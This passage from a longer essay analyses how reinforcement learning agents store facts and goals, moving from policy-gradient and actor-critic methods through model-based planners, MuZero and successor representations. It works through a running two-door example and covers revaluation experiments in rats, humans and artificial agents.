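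More demanding kinds of agency may need more than this. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* attributes minimal agency to artificial reinforcement learners, but something like acting for reasons only to those that search ahead with a model. Intention is harder to settle because the everyday notion suggests planning and some grasp of causes, yet people also do things intentionally out of habit. A driver who brakes at a red light without thinking still means to stop. If that is enough for intention, a model-free agent may intend to reach A without working out a route.

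### What a bare policy keeps

At the fork, policy-gradient training produces a strong tendency to go left, which is right for any rewards that rank A above B. The rewards for leaving A and B could be 10 and 5, 1,000 and 999, or −5 and −10. The trained tendency would be the same in each case, but the action values would differ. At this fork, the finished policy therefore keeps only the order of the two actions, while Q also keeps how much each returns.

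Halfway through training, the agent's tendency to go left may carry a little more information about the rewards. If leaving B gave 9 instead of 5, going left would return only 0.9 more than going right, so the agent would learn more slowly. But a moderate tendency to go left could result from either a small difference between the rewards or a short period of training.

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), describe four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for these actions. It always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but the fourth has the same weight as the first, even though it brings three times as much juice. Nobody could recover the amounts, or even their order, from these weights.

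On Millikan's approach, one could argue that a policy's tendency to go left describes something, because going left helps the agent in the normal way only if left is the better door. Its content would be "left is better here; go left". Training supports the directive half more directly than it does for Q, since the tendency grew because going left brought higher returns. Ward's test counts against the tendency describing anything, because under that test a tendency that only ever leads to one movement at a simulated fork is a trigger, however it arose. A deep policy network may also hold more in its hidden layers than its output shows, since researchers have decoded plans from the hidden layers of some such networks.

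### Values that last only as long as the lesson

The absence of stored values makes policy-gradient methods attractive to neuroscientists who doubt that brains compute values. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that these methods still need values in order to learn. Their argument starts from the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to change a policy's parameters θ:

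∇J = E[ Q(s,a) ∇ log π(s,a) ]

J is the expected return, π(s,a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, E is an average over the states and actions the agent meets, and ∇ is the slope with respect to θ. The formula makes each action more or less likely in proportion to its action value. An agent that doesn't store Q has to estimate it another way. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, uses the return the agent has just received.

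At the fork, a single parameter controls the tendency to go left, and both directions are equally likely at first. The slope of log π is then 0.5 for going left and −0.5 for going right. Before scaling by the step size, a run to the left, which returns 9, raises the parameter by 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, and a run to the right, which returns 4.5, lowers it by 2.25. The runs are equally common, so the average change is 1.125 toward going left.

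If the agent used the immediate reward instead of the return, both pushes would be 0, because neither door gives an immediate reward, and the agent would never learn to prefer left. Fox and Loewenstein suggest that researchers overlook this because many behavioural experiments use bandit problems, in which someone chooses between options that give immediate rewards. In these problems, an option's expected reward equals its action value.

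The values in REINFORCE have been called "volatile" because the agent doesn't keep them from one episode to the next. Value-based agents do the reverse, storing values and working out a policy from them whenever they act. Some policy-gradient methods don't compute the return directly, but keep a running trace of the states and actions visited, from which one could calculate a value.

One can fairly object that the return from one run is a record of what happened, which is weaker than a prediction. In the gamble, REINFORCE would use 18 after one run to the left and 0 after another, without ever having to compute the average of 9. Fox and Loewenstein's argument shows that learning has to use information about returns, but not that a trained policy contains an estimate of them, and they don't claim that it does. They model an animal with the whole algorithm, including the parts that run only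 during learning. Someone examining a finished network would no longer find the volatile values.

### Do brains store values?

Hayden and Niv argue against stored values, but what they mean by "value" is slightly different from an action value. They mean the worth of a single item, such as an orange, on a common scale for comparing it with anything else. This is closer to the reward for leaving A than to the expected return of 9. They concede that adding different rewards into a return requires some common scale, though not necessarily one with all the properties economists assume.

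Much of the evidence for such a scale comes from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, whose activity rises and falls with the value of what is on offer. Hayden and Niv argue that this activity may instead reflect a preference between the options. In an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, the response to an option was low when the alternative was better and high when it was worse. A fixed value shouldn't depend on the alternative in this way. A stricter test would check whether two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together produce the same activity as a single offer of 0.2 ml, but Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had done it.

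They also describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned to choose within two pairs of options. One pair sometimes gave rewards, and the other sometimes gave punishments. Later, people had to choose between the worse option of the rewarding pair and the better option of the punishing pair. They tended to pick the option that sometimes punished them, even though the other one returned more on average. People would make this mistake if they had learned only which option to choose and which to avoid within each pair, rather than how much each option returned.

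The experiment is good evidence that people did not store values on one absolute scale in that task, but they might still have stored each option's value relative to the other option in the pair. Fox and Loewenstein take many of the criticisms seriously and disagree mainly about the remedy. Replacing Q-learning with a policy-gradient method keeps the goal of maximising expected return, which is itself defined in terms of value. They would rather question the assumptions behind that goal, such as exponential discounting and indifference to risk.

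### Predictions and instructions in an actor-critic agent

Actor-critic agents seem to separate the roles that Q combines, since the critic only predicts and the actor only chooses. The critic learns only state values, so it stores no value for going left. Hayden and Niv conclude that one can't read action values from either part. Someone who knew where the doors led could still calculate the action values at the fork. A well-trained critic assigns 10 to room A and 5 to room B, and discounting by 0.9 gives 9 and 4.5.

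The critic's estimate of 6.75 for S also changes the pushes on the policy's parameter. A run in either direction now pushes it up by 2.25 × 0.5 = 1.125, because a run to the right returns less than the estimate and the slope for that action is negative. The average push is the same as in REINFORCE, but every run now improves the policy. After training, an engineer can delete the critic without changing what the agent does, because the actor chooses actions without it.

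Separating prediction from instruction in this way doesn't separate the environment from the reward. Once the actor has learned to go left every time, the critic's value for S is 9. Both that value and the actor's tendency to go left depend on where the left-hand door leads and on the reward for leaving A. If that reward drops from 10 to 1, the 9 becomes a false prediction and going left becomes the wrong choice. Changing the critic's value for A from 10 to 1 by hand would correct neither the value for S nor the tendency to go left, because the agent would still have to go through the left-hand door again to learn that it now leads to a smaller reward.

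## How far do model-based agents keep facts and goals apart?

An agent that plans with a model stores where each door leads separately from the reward in each room. It can therefore correct the reward for leaving A and then recalculate the value of going left without going through the left-hand door again.

The agent needs no stored action values to choose at the fork, S. It looks up where left leads and finds A, where the only action gives 10. Discounted by one step, going left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The same calculation for the right-hand door gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent goes left and can then discard both values. The Q-learner has the same 9 stored in its table, whereas the planner calculated it from transitions and rewards that it still has.

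The computation needed to look ahead grows quickly with the number of steps. With two actions available at every step, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten actions and over a million of twenty. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, describe two ways to reduce this computation. Pruning means searching only some of the sequences, at the risk of missing a good or bad outcome. Caching, which model-free agents use, means storing long-term values so that the agent doesn't have to search for them.

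### The revaluation test

Suppose leaving A now gives 0. An experimenter puts the agent in A without letting it use the left-hand door. The agent leaves and receives nothing. The experimenter then returns it to S and watches which way it goes.

The planner has replaced the 10 in its model with 0. At S it calculates 0.9 × 0 = 0 for left and 4.5 for right, so it goes right at once. The Q-learner has lowered Q(A,leave) to 0, but its Q(S,left) is still 9, so it goes left. One trip through the left-hand door corrects Q(S,left) if the step size is 1, but with a step size of 0.1 the agent needs seven trips before the value falls below 4.5.

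This is a revaluation test. The experimenter changes one part of the task, lets the agent experience only that part, and checks whether its behaviour elsewhere adjusts. The experimenter can also change the transitions, for example by blocking a route in a maze. Before the change, the two agents behave identically.

### Rats in mazes and at levers

Psychologists ran tests of this kind on rats long before reinforcement learning programs existed. *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* (Shea, Krug and Tobler, 2008) describes one that Blodgett published in 1929. Some rats first explored a maze that contained no food. When food later appeared in a fixed place, rats new to the maze took several trials to learn to go straight to it. The rats that had already explored the maze did so on the first trial after they found the food.

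This is called latent learning, and plain Q-learning can't explain it. A Q-learner whose table starts at zero would still have only zeros after any amount of exploration in a maze without rewards. The rats must have stored something about the layout that didn't depend on the food. A record of which places tend to follow which might have been enough, without a full transition model.

Outcome devaluation is closer to the test at the fork. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that releases food pellets and then push open a flap to get them. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that makes the rat ill. Finally, they give the rat the lever again but deliver no food, so it can't learn during the test that pressing brings something it no longer wants.

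According to Daw and colleagues, the result depends on the amount of training. After moderate training, rats press the lever less if the food has lost its appeal. After extensive training, this devaluation often makes no difference, and psychologists then call the pressing a habit. Pushing the flap, which comes just before the food, can remain sensitive to devaluation even when lever pressing has become a habit. Actions can also stay sensitive after long training if the task has several actions and several kinds of food.

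Daw and colleagues explain this pattern with two controllers that work in parallel. One searches a model, the other uses cached values, and whichever has the less uncertain estimate decides. Early in training, the cached values rest on little experience, so the model-based controller tends to decide. Errors in the model add up over a long search, so they put this controller at less of a disadvantage for the flap than for the lever. The theory fits results that had seemed unrelated, though Daw and colleagues admit that the evidence for where the model-based controller is in the brain is much weaker than for the habit system. Shea and colleagues cite recordings that suggest a search of some kind. Before a rat chose between two paths, cells in its hippocampus that respond to particular places became active in sequence, first for places along one path and then for places along the other.

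Daw and colleagues also divide the model more finely than reinforcement learning usually does, into transitions, outcomes (such as a pellet behind the flap) and utilities (how desirable each outcome is to the animal). Feeding the rat changes the utility of a pellet, but the lever still releases pellets. A standard reward function merges outcomes and utilities, so we can't tell from an entry of 10 for leaving A whether room A contains a lot of food or the agent is very hungry.

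### Planners that also store values

Most artificial planners look only a few steps ahead and use a stored value for whatever lies beyond. Suppose a hallway separates the left-hand door from A, and the agent has stored a value of 9 for the hallway. A planner that looks one step ahead calculates 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for going left. If the experimenter then puts the agent in A and it learns that leaving now gives 0, its reward model is correct, but the stored value of the hallway is still 9, so it goes left and fails the test.

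*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) presents a revaluation test for artificial agents. The task has two end points, with rewards of 4 and 2. Once an agent has learned the task, the reward of 4 drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small area around that end point. It can't leave this area without ending the episode. An agent that passes the test will head for the other end point from nearly everywhere outside that area.

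On a small grid, three planners learned the original task about equally well, but only one passed the test. It kept recalculating the values of randomly chosen states, so new information spread across the grid. Another recalculated only the value of the state it was in, so it had the hallway problem. The third used a model that predicted where the agent would be after two steps, given only the first action. Because the outcome also depends on the second action, the model had learned to predict the result of whatever the agent usually did next. For a corridor leading to the fork, it would predict that the agent ends up in A, because the agent had always turned left. That prediction depends on the old goal, even though it looks like a fact about the environment.

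Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn to predict camera images and rewards, on a simulated arm that reaches for one of two targets. Both failed to adapt when one target lost value. When DreamerV2 kept its old experience for training, its reward model continued to overestimate that target. When the researchers cleared the old experience, the model learned the new reward but forgot the rewards elsewhere.

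PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed because it was difficult to update one part of a neural network without damaging the rest, not because they had fused the environment with the reward. Each has a separate reward predictor, and the researchers could plot its mistakes on a map. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), both agents passed once their memory dropped outdated experience from the affected area and kept the rest. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) instead divides the environment among several models, so that a change in one area doesn't have to disturb the others.

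A model-free agent can also have a memory of this kind. Many deep Q-learning agents keep a replay buffer, a list of past steps that each record a state, an action, a reward and the next state. At the fork, the buffer would contain the step "S, left, 0, A". Once Q(A,leave) has dropped to 0, replaying that old step sets Q(S,left) to 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, without another trip through the door. But the buffer still contains old records of leaving A for 10, and replaying those would push Q(A,leave) back up. During training, then, a model-free agent may store plain facts about the environment alongside its action values, but the finished network doesn't include the buffer.

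### Models that only have to get the values right

So far the planners' models have described the environment correctly, at least before the change. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model of limited size should focus on what planning requires. They define value equivalence relative to a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that assign a number to each state, such as estimates of state values. Two models are value-equivalent if one step of the Bellman equation gives the same results in both for all of those policies and functions.

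Suppose there is a third room, C, and the function assigns 10 to A, 5 to B and 15 to C. In the real environment, left leads to A, so the Bellman equation gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. A false model in which left leads to B or C with equal probability gives 0.9 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 15), which is also 9, so the false model is equivalent to the real environment for this function. The results differ for a second function that assigns 0 to A, 5 to B and 15 to C, because the real environment then gives 0 and the false model still gives 9.

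Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions can only reduce the set of equivalent models. With known rewards and n states, n linearly independent functions are enough to leave only the true transitions, provided that the policies together cover every action. A designer can use far fewer policies and functions than that. In experiments on small grids, a ball-catching game and the task of balancing a pole on a cart, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models fitted to predict the next state, especially when the models had little capacity.

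*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets a weaker requirement. A model qualifies if every policy in the chosen set has the same state values in the model as in the environment. Many false models meet this condition even for the set of all policies, and planning with any of them still produces an optimal policy for the environment. One such model of a four-room grid contained diagonal moves that the real grid doesn't allow. In such a model, features that never affect the values, such as the background of an image, can behave in any way.

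The fork with swapped doors is another example. Its odd rewards for the two moves give every policy the same values as in the original fork, so a planner with this model correctly goes left. But the planner fails the revaluation test even if it searches to the end.

| | Accurate model | Model with swapped doors |
|---|---|---|
| Left, while A gives 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
| Right, while A gives 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | −4.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 |
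| Left, once A gives 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
| Right, once A gives 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | −4.5 + 0.9 × 0 = −4.5 |

The planner with swapped doors has correctly learned that A gives nothing, but when it goes through the left-hand door to avoid A, it ends up in A. The proof of optimal planning still holds, because it applies only to the rewards for which the model was equivalent. The model has separate entries for transitions and rewards, but its transitions are usable only with the original goal.

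### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero, the best-known agent of this type, learned to play Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) report in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, and beat the best model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

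MuZero's first network turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value. To choose a move, MuZero applies the second network repeatedly to search through possible futures, guided by the third network's policy and value estimates. It therefore uses cached estimates as well as planning. In Atari, it played well even when it used the policy network without search.

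During training, the networks predict five steps ahead along moves the agent actually made. Training adjusts their predictions to match the rewards received, the policies recommended by the search, and estimates of the return. Nothing requires a hidden state to match the next screen or the true state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". If a detail of the screen never affects rewards, values or good moves, nothing in the training pushes the model to keep it. The reward therefore helps determine which facts the model contains.

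Grimm and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption, reducing MuZero's training error also reduces the error in proper value equivalence, but only for the policy the agent is following. Optimal planning needs equivalence for many more policies. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measures how much this matters. The researchers trained agents to balance a pole, land a simulated spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually produced.

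The predictions were accurate for a step or two but got worse further ahead, and they were also worse for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. He and colleagues then removed the learned policy's guidance and let the search try all actions equally. Planning still worked well with the true environment, but with MuZero's model it worked to some extent for the pole and failed completely in the other two tasks. In normal use, the policy keeps the search to moves for which the model is reliable.

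Some of this would happen to any model that learns from an agent's own experience, including one that predicts images, because the agent collects little data about moves it rarely makes. He et al. didn't test other kinds of model, but they suspect that learning to predict observations might help when data are scarce, because an image provides much more to learn from than a reward.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's hidden states by training it with a decoder, an extra network that turns a hidden state back into a picture. In Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few steps and then blurred. The decoded Atari screens were less accurate, and the ball in Breakout was sometimes missing. Because the decoder was trained together with the other networks, the training encouraged the hidden states to keep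 the information needed to reconstruct the picture. An ordinary MuZero agent isn't trained this way, so these results probably overstate how much of the board it keeps.

In Gomoku, MuZero's search sometimes continues past the end of the game, into positions that can't occur. The boards decoded from the model's internal state there were blurry, but the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten more moves. The state therefore still encoded who had won when it no longer clearly encoded where the stones were.

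MuZero has also failed a revaluation test. Wan and colleagues cite a study by Van Seijen and colleagues in which MuZero didn't adapt to a local change in reward, even on simple tasks. They attribute this partly to cached values, since MuZero updates its value estimates only for states it has visited. A model with the wrong transitions, as in the fork with swapped doors, could produce the same failure, so we can't tell from the test alone which was the cause.

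Agents such as PlaNet and DreamerV2 arguably separate facts from goals more fully, because they must predict what the camera will show whether or not it affects the reward. However, this uses much of the model's capacity on irrelevant detail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can support good decisions even if it reconstructs images badly, and that a visually accurate model can miss a small detail that determines the reward. In Breakout, for example, the ball takes up only a few pixels.

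### Goals in the states themselves

Even a model that predicts every transition correctly needs a set of states, and *Goals and the Structure of Experience* argues that this set depends on the goal. Someone who only wants to reach a park can treat all routes there as the same. If they also want coffee on the way, they have to distinguish routes that pass a café from routes that don't. The paper defines a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that rank equally form a single "telic state", so changing the goal changes the states.

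On this view, an agent that cares only about the total reward has no reason to distinguish the original fork from its twin, since going left returns the same amount in both. This resembles value equivalence, except that the goal now determines the states as well as the transitions between them. But the agent still needs a factual model of how the environment responds to its actions in order to know which experiences a policy makes likely. The paper assumes a fixed model and doesn't explain how the agent learns it. The authors acknowledge that their predictions about the brain are speculative, including the prediction that areas thought to encode states and areas thought to encode value jointly encode telic states.

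One can still read the parts of a model-based agent as beliefs and desires. The transition model supplies the beliefs, the reward model and any stored values supply the desires, and planning combines them, as Millikan says a creature with separate beliefs and desires must. This reading also explains why a planner pursues whatever its stored estimates favour rather than simply pursuing reward. If leaving A stopped producing reward, an agent that had not yet learned of the change would still head for A.

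The reward model doesn't fit well as a desire, though. The planner changes its entry for leaving A from 10 to 0 because the 10 turned out to be wrong, as one would revise a belief. The utilities in the account by Daw and colleagues are closer to what we ordinarily mean by desires. A rat that has eaten its fill stops wanting pellets without discovering that it was mistaken about them.

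## What does a successor representation separate?

A planner keeps transitions and rewards separate, but it has to search through them whenever it makes a choice. A Q-learner can choose immediately because it has already combined them. An agent can compromise by learning how often it will visit each state, learning the rewards separately, and multiplying the two when it has to act. The learned visit frequencies are called the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* as a way of generalising between states. He argued that two states should have similar representations if similar states follow them.

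### Expected visits

The successor representation is a learned table, M, of discounted occupancies under a policy π. Dayan's table has one row for each state the agent might start from and one column for each state it might visit. The table here has a row for each action, which lets the agent compare actions directly.

The fork, the gamble and the twin all have a Q(S,left) of 9, but their rows for going left are different:

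| Environment | S | A | Empty room | C | Visits times rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Gamble | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 × 20 + 0.45 × 0 = 9 |
| Twin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

The agent can learn these rows with nearly the same rule that Yau and colleagues used for their belief maps, which counts visits instead of the rewards that Q-learning counts. After each step, the agent updates the whole row for the action it just took, using the row for the action its policy takes in the next state. Unlike Yau's agents, a successor agent uses the table to choose its actions.

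The rule does not use reward, so an agent can learn the table in a maze without any. This would explain the latent learning in Blodgett's rats. When the agent finds food, it changes one number in its list of rewards, which raises the value of every place from which it expects to reach the food.

A single entry doesn't show when a visit will happen. An occupancy of 0.81 could mean a certain visit in two steps or a 90% chance of a visit in one. But comparing rows can show where an action leads. Subtracting the 1 for S from the fork's row for going left leaves 0.9 times the row for leaving A, so left must lead to A. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, note that a complete table has full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. For an observer who knows the policy and the discount factor, only one transition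 model therefore fits the table, whereas every transition model fits a table of action values.

### Swapping the rewards or the links

The transitions may be recoverable from the table, but a successor agent doesn't recover them when it acts. Suppose we add a room on each side of the fork, so A leads to X and B leads to Y. Leaving X gives a reward of 10, leaving Y gives 5, and nothing else gives a reward. The row for going left now has 1 for S, 0.9 for A and 0.81 for X. The row for going right has 1 for S, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for Y. The agent values left at 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and right at 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, so it goes left.

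First, an experimenter swaps the rewards. The agent starts a few runs in X and in Y and learns that leaving X now gives 5 and leaving Y gives 10. Back at S, it multiplies the old rows of its table by the new rewards, gets 4.05 for left and 8.1 for right, and goes right immediately. As *Reward Bases* points out, recomputing the values is trivial once an agent has the table.

The experimenter then restores the rewards and swaps the links, so that A leads to Y and B leads to X. The agent starts only in A or B, and it learns correctly there. Its row for A now has 0.9 for Y, so A is worth 4.5, and B is now worth 9. But the learning rule changes only the row for the action just taken, and the agent has not gone through either door at S. Its row for going left still has 0.81 for X, so it still values left at 8.1 and right at 4.05, goes left, and ends up in Y. A planner would replace the two links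 in its model and recalculate 4.05 for left and 8.1 for right.

| Agent | At first | Rewards swapped | Links swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Left | Right | Right |
| Successor agent | Left | Right | Left |
| Q-learner | Left | Left | Left |

Even with a step size of 1, one trip through the left-hand door isn't enough to correct this. It lowers the value of left to 4.05, which only ties with the value of right, because the row for going right still includes the visit to Y. The agent also has to go through the right-hand door. It could avoid both trips by replaying old steps such as "S, left, A" from memory.

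In the meantime, the table's rows are inconsistent with each other. Using the old row at S and the new rows elsewhere to work out where left leads would give a probability of 1 for A, 0.9 for X and −0.9 for Y.

The rows at S are out of date because they store predictions two steps ahead. The old goal did not cause this failure, since the agent has no choices to make after the first door. The agent would make the same mistake if it had learned the rows by wandering at random.

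### A trace of the old goal

The old goal does affect the table when there are choices further on. For example, a corridor could lead to S, the original fork, where leaving A gives 10 and leaving B gives 5. In the corridor, the agent can go forward to S or leave by a side door, which gives 11 at once. Its policy at S is to go left, so the row for going forward has 0.9 for S, 0.81 for A and 0 for B. Going forward is therefore worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which is less than 11, so the agent takes the side door.

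Now the reward for leaving B rises to 20, and the agent learns this by starting in B. If we then put it at S, it will go right, because its row for going right has 0.9 for B, which makes going right worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. In the corridor, however, its row for going forward still has 0 for B. It therefore values going forward at 8.1 and takes the side door for 11, although going forward and then right would return 0.81 × 20 = 16.2.

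The 0 for B was an accurate prediction about an agent that always goes left at S, but the agent went left only because A used to have the larger reward. Like the two-step model that Wan and colleagues tested, the table therefore contains information about the earlier goal. An observer with a map could tell from the 0 that A once had the higher value, though not by how much. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* makes the table's dependence on the policy explicit by writing it as M^π.

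One way to remove the trace is to compute the table for an agent that picks its actions at random. The row for going forward then has 0.405 for A and 0.405 for B. With the new reward, going forward is worth 0.405 × 10 + 0.405 × 20 = 12.15, so the agent correctly ignores the side door. But 12.15 is an underestimate, because an agent that has learned about the reward of 20 won't choose at random when it gets to S.

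### Successor features and stored policies

A column for every state is impractical in a large environment. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) replace states with features, numbers that describe what happens at each step. They write the reward as a weighted sum of the features, r = φ·w, where φ is the list of features and w is the list of weights. The successor features ψ(s,a) are the expected discounted sums of the features under a policy, and the action value is ψ(s,a)·w.

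Suppose leaving A gives two units of food, leaving B gives one unit of water, and each unit has a weight of 5. Going left has successor features of 1.8 food and no water, and going right has no food and 0.9 water. The action values are again 9 and 4.5. If the agent becomes thirsty and the weight of water rises to 15, going right is worth 13.5, so the agent changes direction without any new experience of the doors.

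Barreto and colleagues use hunger and thirst as an example, and suggest that the weights could reflect an agent's taste at a given moment. That would make the weights similar to the utilities that Daw and colleagues distinguish from outcomes. But Barreto and colleagues also mention that a weight could reflect how available something is as well as how desirable it is, so the weights don't necessarily hold only the goal. For example, the weight on water could drop to 0 because the agent has had enough to drink or because the tap is dry.

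Successor features don't necessarily hold all the facts, either. In the twin, room C would contain two units of food. In the gamble, A would contain four units, and the agent would get there half the time. In both cases, going left has successor features of 1.8 food and no water, as in the fork. A table with a column for each room distinguishes the three environments, but food and water features merge them again. Designers have reason to accept this because they need no more features than there are rewarded transitions.

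To handle the dependence on a policy, Barreto and colleagues store successor features for several policies, each learned for a different task. When the weights change, the agent calculates every action's value under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value overall. They call this generalised policy improvement. If the estimates are accurate, the agent does at least as well as it would by following any one stored policy, and can do better than all of them.

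In the corridor, an agent that had already learned a task in which B was the better room would have a second row for going forward, with 0.81 for B. Once it learned that leaving B gives 20, it would use that row to get 16.2 and ignore the side door. An agent whose stored policies all go left at S would still fail. Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. The limit grows with the distance between the new weights and the closest weights with a stored policy.

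In one experiment, an agent using the method moved through a simulated building with four rooms, collecting objects of three kinds on the way to a goal. The rewards for the three kinds changed every 20,000 steps, making 250 tasks in all. The agent's average return was more than double that of a method that also reused old policies, which got about twice as much as Q-learning. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on four target positions also improved at reaching eight others it had not trained on.

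### A policy for every reward

Stored policies help only if one of them suits the new reward. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, try to prepare for every reward in advance. A list of numbers, z, stands for the goal, and the agent has a policy π_z for each possible list. It learns a forward function F and a backward function B, so that

M(s,a; x,u) ≈ F(s,a,z)·B(x,u) ρ(x,u)

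where M is the occupancy under π_z and ρ(x,u) is the share of the training data in which the agent takes action u in state x. Training uses random lists z and no rewards at all. When someone supplies a reward function, the agent multiplies B by the reward at each step in the data and takes the average, which gives the z for that reward. From then on it takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z.

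In a small environment, the function B can have a separate slot for each state and action. Then z is just the list of rewards, and F(s,a,z) is a row of the successor table for the policy that is best for those rewards. If z has 10 for leaving A and 5 for leaving B, the row for going forward in the corridor has 0.81 in the slot for leaving A. If the reward for leaving B changes to 20, the 0.81 moves to the slot for leaving B. The agent then values going forward at 16.2 and passes the corridor test without further training. Touati and Ollivier prove that with perfect training the policy is optimal for any bounded reward.

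The predictions in F still depend on a goal, but on the current one rather than an old one. If the links were swapped so that A led to Y, the row for going left would still wrongly contain X, whatever the reward, until the agent trained on steps from the changed environment.

Perfect training also requires z to contain at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. Touati and Ollivier used far fewer, about 100 for navigation, and tested the agent in mazes, the video game Ms. Pac-Man and a robot-arm task. A shorter list loses information, and the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for some rewards, the resulting errors in the action values can be arbitrarily large. They also point out that the training is circular, because F defines the policies and the policies determine what F should predict, and they find no guarantee that it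 converges.

Their alternative predicts visits under one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and then improves on that policy once for each new reward. Across ten simulated control domains, it performed 24% better on average than the original method at tasks with new rewards. But the fixed policy brings back the problem in the corridor. If whoever collected the data nearly always went left at S, the row for going forward would contain almost no predicted visits to B, and the agent would take the side door.

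Agents that accept a new reward in this way are now called behavioural foundation models, and the setting is called zero-shot reinforcement learning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the setting as one where the transitions stay fixed while the reward varies, and where the agent may not train further or plan once the new reward is known. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes a common aim, which is a household robot that can do new chores without training for each one.

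*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds z by linear regression on a sample of rewards. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), if the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features, ordinary regression recovers it exactly and the policy is optimal. As *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) notes, world models are the main alternative, but they need a planning algorithm to turn a new reward into behaviour.

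### Do people use successor representations?

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test that Momennejad and colleagues ran in 2017, much like the one with rooms X and Y. Participants first saw two sequences of three images, each followed by a different reward. Next they saw only the second and third images of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third images swapped. Finally they chose between the first images of the two sequences, which they had not seen since the change.

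People adapted better to swapped rewards than to swapped images, as successor agents would. They also had trouble when a new reward appeared somewhere they had rarely gone, as in the corridor. But they coped with swapped images more often than a pure successor agent would, so Momennejad and colleagues favoured the explanation that people combine a successor representation with some use of a model.

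A planner that learns new links more slowly than new rewards would also do worse when the links change. But it would do well in the corridor, because it doesn't store a 0 for B. The corridor result is therefore important evidence for a successor representation, but a much larger study failed to reproduce it.

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, tested 520 people online, half of them high-risk drinkers. Participants navigated an environment with ten states and four paths. They had 24 trials to learn the best path, then nine that started partway through, where they could discover a change in either the reward or the links between states. In the five final trials they started from the beginning again, without feedback. The odds of switching to the new best path were about 25 times as high after a change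 in reward as after a change in the links. But people did about as well when the new reward was in a place they had rarely visited as when it was in a familiar one.

Musial and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a successor representation for a random policy, combined with some model-free learning. The first four trials forced participants to take each path once, which may have left them with a map in which all the paths were equally likely, like the 0.405 for each room in the corridor example. Such a map works when rewards change anywhere but fails when the links change. It fitted the choices somewhat better than the slow-learning planner did. People also answered faster after a change in the links (552 milliseconds on average) than after a change in reward (599 milliseconds), which is hard to explain if they were planning by searching through the links.

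The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and they can't rule out the planner. They had also planned to look for a map that depends even more on past goals. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* proposes that some people keep track only of visits to states that have been rewarding. Someone with this kind of map would represent their workplace by how often they expect to end up in a bar, but not by how often they expect to be in the car or at home. Musial and colleagues found no clear sign of this kind of map in either group of drinkers.

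They suggest separating the two remaining explanations by giving people more trials with the changed links before returning them to the start. A slow-learning planner would gradually start choosing the right path, but a successor agent would keep making the same mistake.

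## What does a goal-conditioned value function separate?

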